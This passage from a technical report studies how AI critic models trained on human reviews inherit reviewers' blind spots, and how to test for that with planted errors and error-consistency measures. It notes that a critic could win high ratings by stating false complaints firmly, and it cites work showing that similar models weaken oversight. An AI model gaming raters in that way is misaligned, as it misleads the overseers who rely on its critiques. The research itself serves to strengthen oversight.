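Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the added term raised the typical share of the gap closed on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

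The most relevant result for critics comes from a simpler test on science questions, in which Burns and colleagues controlled the kind of mistakes in the labels. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features that a language model computes for each question. The supervisor classifier used only some of the features. The student classifier had all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

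They also tried a mixture, adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student recovered to about that supervisor's level, removing the random errors and keeping the systematic ones. Human misses should work in roughly the same way, with the model smoothing out lapses and learning blind spots.

In another test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by putting the supervisor's answer into the prompt, phrased as the opinion of someone asking what the model thought. The share of the gap the student closed fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

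A reviewer pool's blind spot is probably easy to imitate. If reviewers almost never mention allocation concealment, the model can match them by never mentioning it, without predicting which papers they will let through. Burns and colleagues also give a reason to expect more copying from human supervision than their main experiments suggest, because language models learn to predict human writing from the start, while the student models in those experiments had not been trained to predict the errors of small models.

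A later theoretical paper, Li and Cai's *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), makes the idea more exact. It studies students that learn by a fixed linear rule and measures their squared error. Such a student inherits the part of its supervisors' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. The paper describes two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better in the case where the supervisors' largest error is one it can't represent. This means that two pools of reviewers with the same overall recall could produce critics of quite different quality.

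Li and Cai also show that supervisors' disagreements don't reveal an error they all share. If every supervisor is wrong by the same amount, their labels are identical to those of better supervisors in a world where the truth differs by that amount. Likewise, if no reviewer ever mentions a flaw, the reviews look the same as they would if no paper contained it. Comparing reviewers is therefore a good way to find lapses, but to find a blind spot they all share, the developer needs some cases with known answers.

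According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), existing theories attribute strong students' departures from their labels to greater capacity, heavier regularisation (constraints that discourage a close fit to the labels) or training that stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse simple neural networks and find that, with plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse with further training. If this carries over to critics, one trained briefly on human reviews should keep more of its earlier abilities than one trained on them for longer. The developer could check this by comparing versions of the critic saved at different points in training.

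A bound that appears in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) ties the improvement to the student's disobedience:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit measures how far the student's predictions depart from the teacher's labels, and ε is a correction term. If the misfit is zero, the bound does not guarantee any improvement. A critic that closely matches held-out human reviews has a small misfit, so a high similarity score is not a good sign if those reviews have blind spots.

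### A skill that training suppresses

A strong student can improve on its labels only if it already has some of the relevant skill. If an imitation-trained critic has kept a skill that it doesn't use, the developer could try to get the critic to use it without teaching it anything new.

The clearest example comes from Maia-2, a chess model that predicts what a player of a given rating would do, mistakes included. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where it blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal states with about 96% accuracy on average. Their accuracy hardly changed with the rating the model was imitating.

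Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move. When the model imitated the weakest players, its rate of finding the best move in these positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Because the earlier layers stayed fixed, the retraining couldn't have added new chess concepts to them, so they already contained the information needed for the better move.

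Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for critics. First, Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, and Jiao and colleagues selected positions that it could already solve when imitating them. If a whole pool of reviewers overlooks a flaw, the critic has no strong reviewers to imitate and must have acquired the skill to find that flaw elsewhere. Second, Jiao and colleagues retrained a separate final layer for each concept, and a layer that worked for one concept did poorly on positions involving others. To restore a critic's lost skill this way, a developer would first have to know which skill was lost.

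*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested language models for suppressed skills. Tsui placed the same wrong answer, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then gave the model a chance to correct it. A model that corrected the user's error but not its own must have had the necessary knowledge.

Tsui uses the term "self-correction blind spot" for the gap between the two conditions, not for a type of flaw that reviewers miss. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's accuracy after its own error to its accuracy after the user's error. If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own, the blind spot is 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open-source models that don't reason at length before answering.

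Tsui attributes the gap to the models' training data. In five widely used fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction, and at least 95% of examples contain no more than one. People who write example answers submit the polished version, so the datasets contain few examples of someone making a mistake and then fixing it. In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 and 170 of these words, respectively.

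Adding "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with, so the 64.5% figure doesn't apply to them.

The cause is the same for critics, since in both cases people leave a behaviour out of the examples. Tsui's results make it more plausible that a critic still has the ability needed for a criticism it seldom writes.

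In other respects the analogy is weaker, because a critic normally reviews someone else's work, and Tsui's models did well in that condition. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) relies on this by having a model review its own earlier work in a fresh session, where the work appears as outside material. So a critic that misses a flaw in someone else's paper doesn't have the problem Tsui measured, even if its problem has a similar origin.

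Most of the errors in the test were also ones that the models could fix. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The rest may have been beyond their ability. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) similarly reports that four open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was. Suppression probably explains some of what critics miss, but these figures suggest that lack of skill still explains a large part of it, at least for models of this size.

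It is also unclear how well adding examples of corrections would work. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models on multiplication and Sudoku solutions with inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the right step. On Sudoku, one model recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of errors that a model had made naturally. Recognition also fell on natural multiplication errors, even though the inserted errors included nearly all the mistakes that models really made. Tsui's 76% reduction comes from tests with inserted errors, so it may overstate how well the fine-tuned model would catch natural ones. Adding criticisms of planted flaws to a critic's training data could likewise fail to teach it to catch natural flaws.

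"Wait" worked because the model had just written the error and only needed to recheck it. A critic reviewing a whole paper could respond to "Wait" by asking for another baseline. A closer equivalent is a specific question, like those Chauvin and colleagues' beginners answered about allocation concealment. If the critic answers correctly on papers with and without the flaw, but doesn't raise the flaw in an ordinary review, then it has the skill but isn't using it. If it answers wrongly, more samples and better prompts are unlikely to be enough.

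## What annotation research shows about models learning their annotators

Before training a critic, a developer can check whether the human critiques contain habits that a model could pick up. Researchers have developed such checks for other data that people write or label, mostly question-answering datasets and ratings of chatbot output. It is an inference that the checks also apply to written critiques.

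### Habits of individual writers

Many datasets come from a small group of paid writers, called annotators. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) asked whether models trained on such data learn the writers' habits along with the task. They used OpenBookQA (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In each experiment they trained BERT-base, a small language model that was strong at the time.

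"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" (Geva et al., 2019) first tests whether adding the annotator's identifier to each example improves a model's accuracy. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain could be chance (p = 0.12), but the other two suggest that information about who wrote an example helps a model predict the answer.

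A model can often identify which annotator wrote an example. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise each dataset's five most productive annotators from the text alone, with everyone else in a sixth category. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. BERT scored 0.76–0.91 on CommonsenseQA, below 0.5 on MNLI, and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

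They then trained the model without any examples written by a group of five less productive annotators, tested it on those examples, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups they tried. On the other two datasets, it was lower for about half the groups.

A drop in accuracy on held-out annotators might only mean that they wrote harder questions. Geva and colleagues tested this by holding out one productive annotator at a time, then moving 10–30% of that person's examples into the training data while keeping its size constant. If the questions were just hard, a few examples shouldn't help much. Accuracy rose by 10–20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely changed on MNLI. The researchers concluded that annotator bias was evident in two of the three datasets. The bias may not have appeared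 in MNLI because that dataset is far larger and its most productive annotators wrote a smaller share of it.

A developer can repeat these tests on critiques if the data contain a code for each reviewer, even an anonymous one. For the identifier test, the developer trains one critic with the reviewer's code in the prompt and one without, then compares how well they predict unseen critiques.

In the recognition test, a classifier predicts which reviewer wrote a critique. It may succeed by spotting favourite phrases, which matter little here. A better version replaces each critique with a list of the flaw types it mentions. If the classifier can still tell the reviewers apart, they probably look for different flaws. The reviewers should have read the same papers, or at least similar ones, because editors may send a statistician and a clinician different manuscripts, and that alone could make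 their critiques differ.

In a hold-out test on critiques, the developer should remove the papers that the held-out reviewers critiqued from the training data, along with every critique of those papers. Several people usually review the same paper, so otherwise the critic will have seen someone else's review of a paper in the test.

All three tests compare reviewers with one another, so they can miss a blind spot that all the reviewers share. The hold-out test can reveal a shared blind spot only if the held-out reviewers come from a different pool, such as statisticians or another journal's reviewers.

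### Habits that start in the instructions

People who write for the same dataset usually read the same instructions, so a habit they share may come from those instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the instructions for 14 datasets, mostly for question answering. They searched each set of instruction examples by hand for repeated phrases of two or more words, merged similar phrases and kept the most frequent as that set's pattern. On average, 73% of the instruction examples followed the pattern, as did about 61% of the examples that annotators then wrote.

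In one dataset about the duration of events, every example in the instructions contained "how long", and so did 88% of the collected questions. Parmar and colleagues compared questions collected with and without examples in the instructions for two datasets, and found that the dominant pattern was much less common without them. The examples therefore probably explain some of the repetition, though "how long" may also be the natural way to ask about duration.

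They next trained models only on examples that followed the pattern and tested them on examples with and without it. The largest gap was on DROP, a dataset of numerical questions about a passage, where the model scored 75.7 out of 100 on questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. Over seven datasets, smaller models averaged 55.9 with the pattern and 42.2 without it. Larger models averaged 54.5 and 50.0, but their average leaves out DROP. On the six datasets in both averages, scores without the pattern were about 16% lower for the smaller models and about 8% lower for the larger ones.

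When Parmar and colleagues trained on all the examples instead, the gap on DROP disappeared, with scores of 76.0 and 78.9. The questions without the pattern were therefore no harder, and the first model had not been trained on them. But over a third of DROP's training questions lacked the pattern, whereas a critic whose reviewers share a blind spot has far fewer examples of what they miss.

For critiques, the instructions are the review form, the guidelines and any sample reviews. A developer could list the flaw types named in these materials and count how often the critiques mention each one. The developer could then train one critic only on comments about the named types and another on all the comments, and test both on planted flaws of named and unnamed types. If only the first critic does badly on the unnamed types, its problem is a lack of examples. If both do badly, those flaws may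 be harder to find, or the full set of critiques may contain too few comments about them.

This goes beyond the original finding, which was about wording rather than what people notice. Instructions also don't always determine what reviewers report. Mäntylä and Lassenius's students, for example, departed from the emphasis of their checklist.

### What raters miss in confident text

Developers who use reinforcement learning often need people to rate the critiques, and raters overlook things too. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had crowdworkers judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by language models. One group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. Another rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

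Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the request, such as a summary that misstates the article, had much less effect. The four rarest types of error had no measurable effect.

A second experiment suggests that raters often didn't notice the factual errors, rather than noticing them and not minding. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 texts. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found an error, leaving out refusals.

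| Style of the text | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers | Inconsistencies found by crowdworkers | Inconsistencies found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, which had the most errors. The figures are rough because 300 texts across five styles, two of which varied the complexity of the language, leaves only about 60 per style. Still, the difference in the factual errors that crowdworkers missed is large.

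Assertive texts also tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, because better texts may sound more confident. But if raters treat critiques the same way, a critic could earn high ratings for false complaints by stating them firmly.

More specific questions might help, as they seemed to help the beginners in Chauvin and colleagues' study. Raters who first checked a text for particular errors gave overall ratings that reflected those errors more closely.

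### How a reward model absorbs a bias

A reward model can learn a bias even if it affects only some of the ratings. Developers commonly train reward models on pairs of outputs, using the Bradley-Terry model. If a critique A has reward r_A and a critique B has reward r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses this model to trace how a bias could pass from raters to a trained model. It focuses on raters whose judgement shifts because of stressful working conditions, but the same algebra applies to any consistent bias.

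Suppose two review comments are equally good, so unbiased raters would choose each half the time. Comment A asks for more baselines, and comment B points out an unsupported conclusion. If 20% of the ratings come from people who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, A's overall share rises to 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 53%. A reward model that fits this share exactly scores A higher than B by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Collecting more ratings from the same people would make the 53% estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

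Reinforcement learning can then amplify the advantage. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the starting model. At the theoretical optimum, the bias multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(0.12/λ), which is 1.13 if λ is 1 and about 3.3 if λ is 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured such a shift in real raters.

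Random errors do less harm, much as lapses do in imitation training. If 70% of careful raters prefer A and a quarter of all ratings are coin flips, A still wins 65% of the time, though its reward advantage shrinks from 0.85 to 0.62. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, which was competitive with training on clean labels. Performance fell more on reasoning tasks than on safety. The model was also robust to a systematic shift in how the labels were calibrated, so consistent errors aren't always harmful. They do more damage when they favour one kind of response over another.

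Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested this kind of bias directly. Their models had to recommend to a person either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. The researchers flipped preference labels that went against the gender stereotype with increasing probability. They fitted reward models to the labels, used each reward model to pick the best responses, and fine-tuned language models on those responses.

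With standard neural reward models, more bias in the labels led to more stereotyped job recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the fine-tuning. Biased labels had much less effect when the reward was a weighted sum of scores on a written rubric. The rubric had an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none that could directly express a preference for the stereotype.

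A rubric for critics could have an item for each type of flaw. Gaebler and colleagues also tried a version in which desirable behaviours could not receive negative weights. For a critic, that rule would prevent raters' dislike of a valid criticism from turning into a penalty for making it. A flaw might still get a weight of zero if raters never cared about it. The developer would then have to set the weight by hand, which requires knowing that the flaw belongs in the rubric.

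### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Reward models often favour features that have little to do with quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models used to judge responses preferred structured ones 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%, and links such biases to the reward models' training data. An obvious remedy is to penalise each extra word.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model using a reward model and a penalty on length. As they increased the penalty, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels when they trained with the same reward model and no penalty, so the penalty caused both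 changes.

A length penalty might remove padding from critiques, but it might also remove the "may" and "possibly" that prompt a reader to check a claim. That would be worrying because Hosking and colleagues' raters missed the most errors in confident text. Nobody has shown that a length penalty has this effect on critics, and the effect might be smaller in a different model.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether the correction worked, because the trained model writes different responses and the new bias may appear only in those. None of the 30 published bias-correction studies they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule this out. They recommend measuring features of the trained model's output other than the one being corrected. For a critic, these should include confidence and how often it mentions each type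 of flaw.

### Human critiques as training text

Two studies compared human critiques with those of language models available by 2024. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) split critiques of chatbot answers into their smallest self-contained points. They defined precision as the share of a critique's points that were factual, and recall as the share of a reference critique's points that the critique being evaluated covered.

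Human critiques had a precision of 83% and a recall of 61%. GPT-3.5 scored 81% and 64%, and AUTO-J, an open model trained to write critiques, scored 76% and 71%. SelFee, another open critic, scored lower than people on both measures. Human critiques had the highest precision, but three of the four models had higher recall.

GPT-4 wrote the reference critiques, so recall measures agreement with GPT-4 about what was worth mentioning, which probably favours other language models. Human critiques also contained only 3.3 points on average, against 8.1 for the models, yet their recall was only 4 percentage points below GPT-3.5's and 10 below AUTO-J's. People seem to have chosen their few points well. A critic that imitates them might learn to be brief and accurate, but it would also learn to stop after a few points.

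Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view while building *CriticEval*, a benchmark for critics. In a trial, people who wrote critiques from scratch sometimes neglected obvious or severe problems. GPT-4 was more thorough, though it made mistakes. Lan and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than Sun and colleagues' scores. Both studies used models that are now old, so the human lead in precision may not have lasted.

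Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 draft the critiques and people revise them. The average revision rate was 25% for critiques of single answers. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts influenced the people revising them, especially on open-ended tasks. A developer who collects training data this way may replace some of the reviewers' omissions with the drafting model's. When the language models they tested critiqued a single answer, overlooking errors was among the most common failures. It would be safer to have people write down the flaws they see before they read the draft.

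## How to test a critic for inherited blind spots

Developers often score a critic by how closely its critiques match those of human reviewers. That score can't reveal an inherited blind spot, because the reviewers have it too.

### Why agreement with reviewers is a poor score

Suppose a paper has ten flaws and its reviewers reported four. Critic A reports the same four. Critic B reports those four and four more that the reviewers missed. With the reviewers' list as the answer key, critic A gets 100% recall and 100% precision despite missing six flaws. Critic B also gets 100% recall, but its precision is only 50% because the four additional flaws it found are counted as errors.

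Real critic models make many correct criticisms that no human reviewer made. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, close to the 84.4% for criticisms that human reviewers had also made. A score based on agreement with human reviewers would count all the unmatched criticisms as mistakes.

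A test built from human reviewers' comments can't show what those reviewers miss, even if every comment is accurate. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected concerns that people had raised about instruction files for coding agents and removed the false ones. Three AI reviewers recovered only 1.3–3.9% of the remaining 1,962. This is good evidence that these AI reviewers miss what people catch, but the list couldn't include concerns that nobody had raised.

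A pooled list of flaws is somewhat better. *PRISM* (2026) measures recall against such a list, and human reviews covered only 31% of the critical flaws. But the list still omits any flaw that nobody in the pool found.

### Building the test

Testers can plant errors in the papers a critic reviews, so that they know where the flaws are even if no human reviewer has noticed them. The first step is to list types of flaw, including some that reviewers usually catch (in trial reports, perhaps biased randomisation) and some that they often miss (perhaps poorly described allocation concealment).

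The flaw types should be of similar importance, since reviewers may reasonably skip trivial errors. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted contradictions in AI papers. At first they had a model alter randomly chosen passages, but it sometimes contradicted a claim in the abstract and sometimes a minor implementation detail. They then had a model draw a graph of each paper, linking its main claims to the evidence and methods behind them, and measured the distance of each altered statement from the nearest main claim by counting the links between them. The review systems they tested generally caught fewer contradictions at greater distances, so distance seems a reasonable measure of importance. A developer could compare flaw types at the same distance.

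Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, describe a planting procedure that a developer could adapt:

1. A program finds equations, claims and descriptions of experiments in the paper's source file.
2. A language model picks some of these passages, rewrites each one to contain an error, and explains the error.
3. A program discards edits that change nothing, overlap another edit or break the formatting.
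4. Another model discards edits that look like typos or aren't really errors.
5. The remaining edits go into the paper.

When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the planted errors by hand, 33 were valid, 5 were ambiguous and 2 weren't errors. A developer should remove the ambiguous cases and the non-errors before testing, or a critic that rightly ignores them will seem to have missed something.

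Nguyen and colleagues put all of a paper's errors into one copy, while Teo and colleagues made a separate copy for each contradiction. Separate copies suit this test better because a reviewer who finds three fatal flaws may stop looking, as one of the BMJ's reviewers did, and the remaining errors could then be mistaken for a blind spot. But separate copies require many more reviews, so a compromise is to plant a few errors in each copy and vary the combination.

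Next, a panel of people reviews the same copies. They should come from the same pool as the reviewers who wrote the training data, but none of their own reviews should be in it. The developer should give them the usual review form without directing them to particular flaws. Several people should read each copy, because one person's miss may be a lapse rather than a shared blind spot. The developer then records which errors each reviewer and each critic caught, and calculates recall for each type of error.

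The critic also has to review clean copies, without the planted errors. Otherwise it could get high recall by making the same complaint about every paper, much as the beginners in Chauvin and colleagues' study complained about harms in nearly every manuscript. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a comment on an unaltered passage may be a false alarm or may identify a flaw that was already there. Clean copies avoid much of this difficulty, because the developer only has to check whether the critic makes the same complaint when the planted error is absent.

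*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) illustrates why this check is needed. It describes a system that withholds doubtful answers to questions about a database. The system withheld 70–90% of the answers with planted errors that a language model had to judge. But it had also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the same answers before the errors were added.

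### Controlling for difficulty

Even on a well-built test, some errors will be hard for everyone to catch. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 image classifiers with very different designs and training. On 46.0% of the images, at least 10 of the 11 models were right, and on another 11.5%, at least 10 were wrong. The models' errors overlapped much more than chance would predict, mostly because some images were very easy or very hard for nearly all of them. When the researchers removed those images, the overlap between many pairs of models fell almost to zero.

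The most useful control for a critic is the same base model with a prompt and no critique training. A version trained with reinforcement learning helps show whether a change comes from imitation or from critique training in general, provided its reward doesn't come from the same reviewers' ratings. All three critics should get the same papers, the same prompt and the same limit on the number of comments.

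The base model's original training probably included published reviews, so the model may already have some of the reviewers' habits. If it does, the comparison understates how much the critic inherited.

A more direct test is to train another critic on the same reviews after deleting every comment about a flaw type that reviewers usually catch. If recall falls on that type and stays the same on others, that would show that omissions in the reviews can cause a blind spot. The developer could also add comments about a type that reviewers usually miss and see whether recall rises. Each version requires another training run, but the comparison doesn't depend on the base model being neutral.

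### A worked example

Suppose a developer plants 200 errors of similar importance. The human panel catches 80 and misses 120. The three critics, all built on the same base model, get the following results (all numbers are invented).

| | Prompted base model | Imitation critic | Reinforcement critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on the 80 errors that humans caught | 48 (60%) | 60 (75%) | 60 (75%) |
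| Recall on the 120 errors that humans missed | 54 (45%) | 24 (20%) | 72 (60%) |
| Gap between these recalls | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Recall on all 200 errors | 51% | 42% | 66% |
| Joint coverage with the human panel | 67% | 52% | 76% |

The base model's gap of 0.15 suggests that the errors humans missed are somewhat harder for the model too. The imitation critic's gap is 0.40 larger than the base model's, and this difference is the evidence that it inherited the reviewers' blind spots. The reinforcement critic's gap is the same as the base model's, because training raised its recall by 15 percentage points on both the errors humans caught and the errors they missed.

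The developer should also look at the two recalls separately. Imitation raised recall by 15 points on the errors that humans caught and lowered it by 25 points on the ones they missed. If imitation had instead raised the first recall to 100% and left the second at 45%, the excess would still be 0.40, but the critic would have improved on one group of errors without getting worse on the other.

Joint coverage is the share of errors that the humans, the critic or both catch. The human panel alone covers 40%. The imitation critic catches 24 errors that the panel missed, which raises coverage to 104 of 200, or 52%, while the base model catches 54 that the panel missed, which raises it to 67%. A developer who wants to help these reviewers would do better to skip imitation training. The 52% and 67% are upper limits, because they assume that the person reading the critique accepts every true criticism.

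If we had chosen the critic that agreed most with the human list, we would have picked the imitation critic, which was the wrong choice. Ignoring comments unrelated to the planted errors, its F1 score against that list is 0.73, compared with 0.57 for the reinforcement critic and 0.53 for the base model.

With 200 errors, the 95% margin on the excess of 0.40 is roughly ±0.18 if we treat the results as independent. Errors in the same paper aren't independent, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate their margins by repeatedly resampling whole papers. Results for a single flaw type are much less certain. With only 20 errors of one type, a recall of 20% has a margin of about ±18 points.

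Gaps in percentage points can also be misleading when a critic catches nearly everything or nearly nothing, so odds are worth comparing too. The base model's odds of catching an error are 1.8 times as high if the humans caught it as if they missed it. For the imitation critic they are 12 times as high, and for the reinforcement critic twice as high.

The example sorts individual errors by whether the panel caught them. Some of the 120 misses will be lapses, which the critic could not have copied because it never saw this panel's reviews. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison by flaw type, where lapses matter less.

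### Measuring agreement in misses

Another way to compare a critic with its reviewers is to ask how often they catch or miss the same errors. This agreement depends partly on how good they are. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of errors will have the same result on 82% of them, and two who each catch half will have the same result on 50%. Error consistency, a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), corrects for this:

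κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed share of errors that the critic and the humans both catch or both miss. The share expected by chance, c_exp, is r_c·r_h + (1 − r_c)(1 − r_h), where r_c is the critic's recall and r_h is the humans' recall. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

In the worked example, the imitation critic and the humans catch the same 60 errors and miss the same 96 out of 200, so their observed agreement, c_obs, is 156/200, or 0.78. The agreement expected by chance is 0.42 × 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.60, or about 0.52, which makes κ about 0.55. For the other two critics, κ is about 0.14.

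Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency to multiple-choice questions. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses the same formula for κ with different values for c_obs and c_exp. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is c_obs. If every question has n options, and the models give the correct one average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, then

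c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

Dividing by n − 1 accounts for the fact that two models can be wrong in different ways. Suppose a test asks which of five steps in a solution contains the error. CAPA counts a critic and a reviewer as agreeing only if they choose the same step, whereas error consistency also counts them as agreeing if they choose different wrong steps. When the data only record whether someone caught an error, CAPA reduces to error consistency, so the values of κ above are also CAPA scores. Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because similarity between free-text answers is much harder to measure.

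*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that error consistency (κ) is a rescaled covariance between a model's results and the share of people who got each item right. It measures whether the same items are difficult for the model and the people, whatever the reason. A rise in κ from 0.14 to 0.55 after imitation training is therefore evidence of inheritance, but a κ of 0.55 alone is not. Because κ is a covariance, the developer can also calculate it from the share of the panel that caught each error, without sorting errors into "caught" and "missed".

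### Comparing what critics and people write about

Another check takes less work because it needs no planted errors. In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) labelled each point in a review by its target, such as the method or the experiments, and its aspect, such as validity, clarity or novelty. They did this by hand for 327 points and used a language model for the rest. The eight models they tested often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticised it, whereas human experts did both.

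Teo and colleagues summarise such differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If h_k is the share of human comments on topic k and m_k is the critic's share, one form is Σ h_k log(h_k / m_k), summed over all topics. It is zero when the shares are identical.

A developer could calculate this before and after imitation training. If training brings the critic closer to its reviewers and reduces the share of its comments that are about conclusions, the developer has a good reason to plant errors in conclusions. Like the counts of code reviewers' comments, this change doesn't establish a blind spot.

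Raising the same topics as people do is also a poor sign of a critic's quality. Of the models and systems that Teo and colleagues compared, AgentReview matched the topics of human criticisms most closely, but it caught far fewer contradictions of main claims than their own system. Part of that difference came from the underlying language models.

### When planted errors mislead

Planted errors are often easier to catch than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed hardware designs and missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs. The real bugs were mistakes language models had made while writing the code. This may be because a planted bug usually changes one visible symbol, while a real one is part of code that a model generated to look right. The database system described earlier withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers its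 model actually produced.

Planting errors carefully can make them more realistic. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports no evidence that experts could reliably distinguish its planted bugs from natural ones. But bugs that look alike to experts may still differ in how hard they are for critics to detect.

If planting makes every error somewhat easier to catch, the comparison between critics is more reliable than the recall figures. But if odd wording makes the errors obvious, all the critics may catch them, and a real difference between the critics won't show up in the test. Teo and colleagues had people read 50 of their planted contradictions. The readers found that 34% didn't fit well with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

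People who plant errors have blind spots too, so they won't plant types of flaws that don't occur to them. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues warn that the language models they used to plant and check errors may share biases with the critics under test, which would make recall look too high. Using a different model to plant errors may help less than expected, because Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

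The developer can reduce this problem by taking flaw types from retraction notices, users' bug reports and reporting checklists such as CONSORT. These sources still leave out flaws that nobody has discovered.

### FindTheFlaws, a source of confirmed errors

Developers can also test a critic on errors that experts have already confirmed. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long answers or arguments, some correct and some flawed, with expert notes on the errors.

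| Dataset | Material | Source of the errors | Who or what confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions in mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4 inserted them into correct solutions | The researchers, by hand |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 difficult science questions | GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and experts revised most of them | Experts, most with PhDs |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians per question and the exam's answer key |
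| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | Models' own mistakes while arguing for opposing answers | Two or three experts per sentence |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs into half of the programs | Test cases and two programmers per problem |

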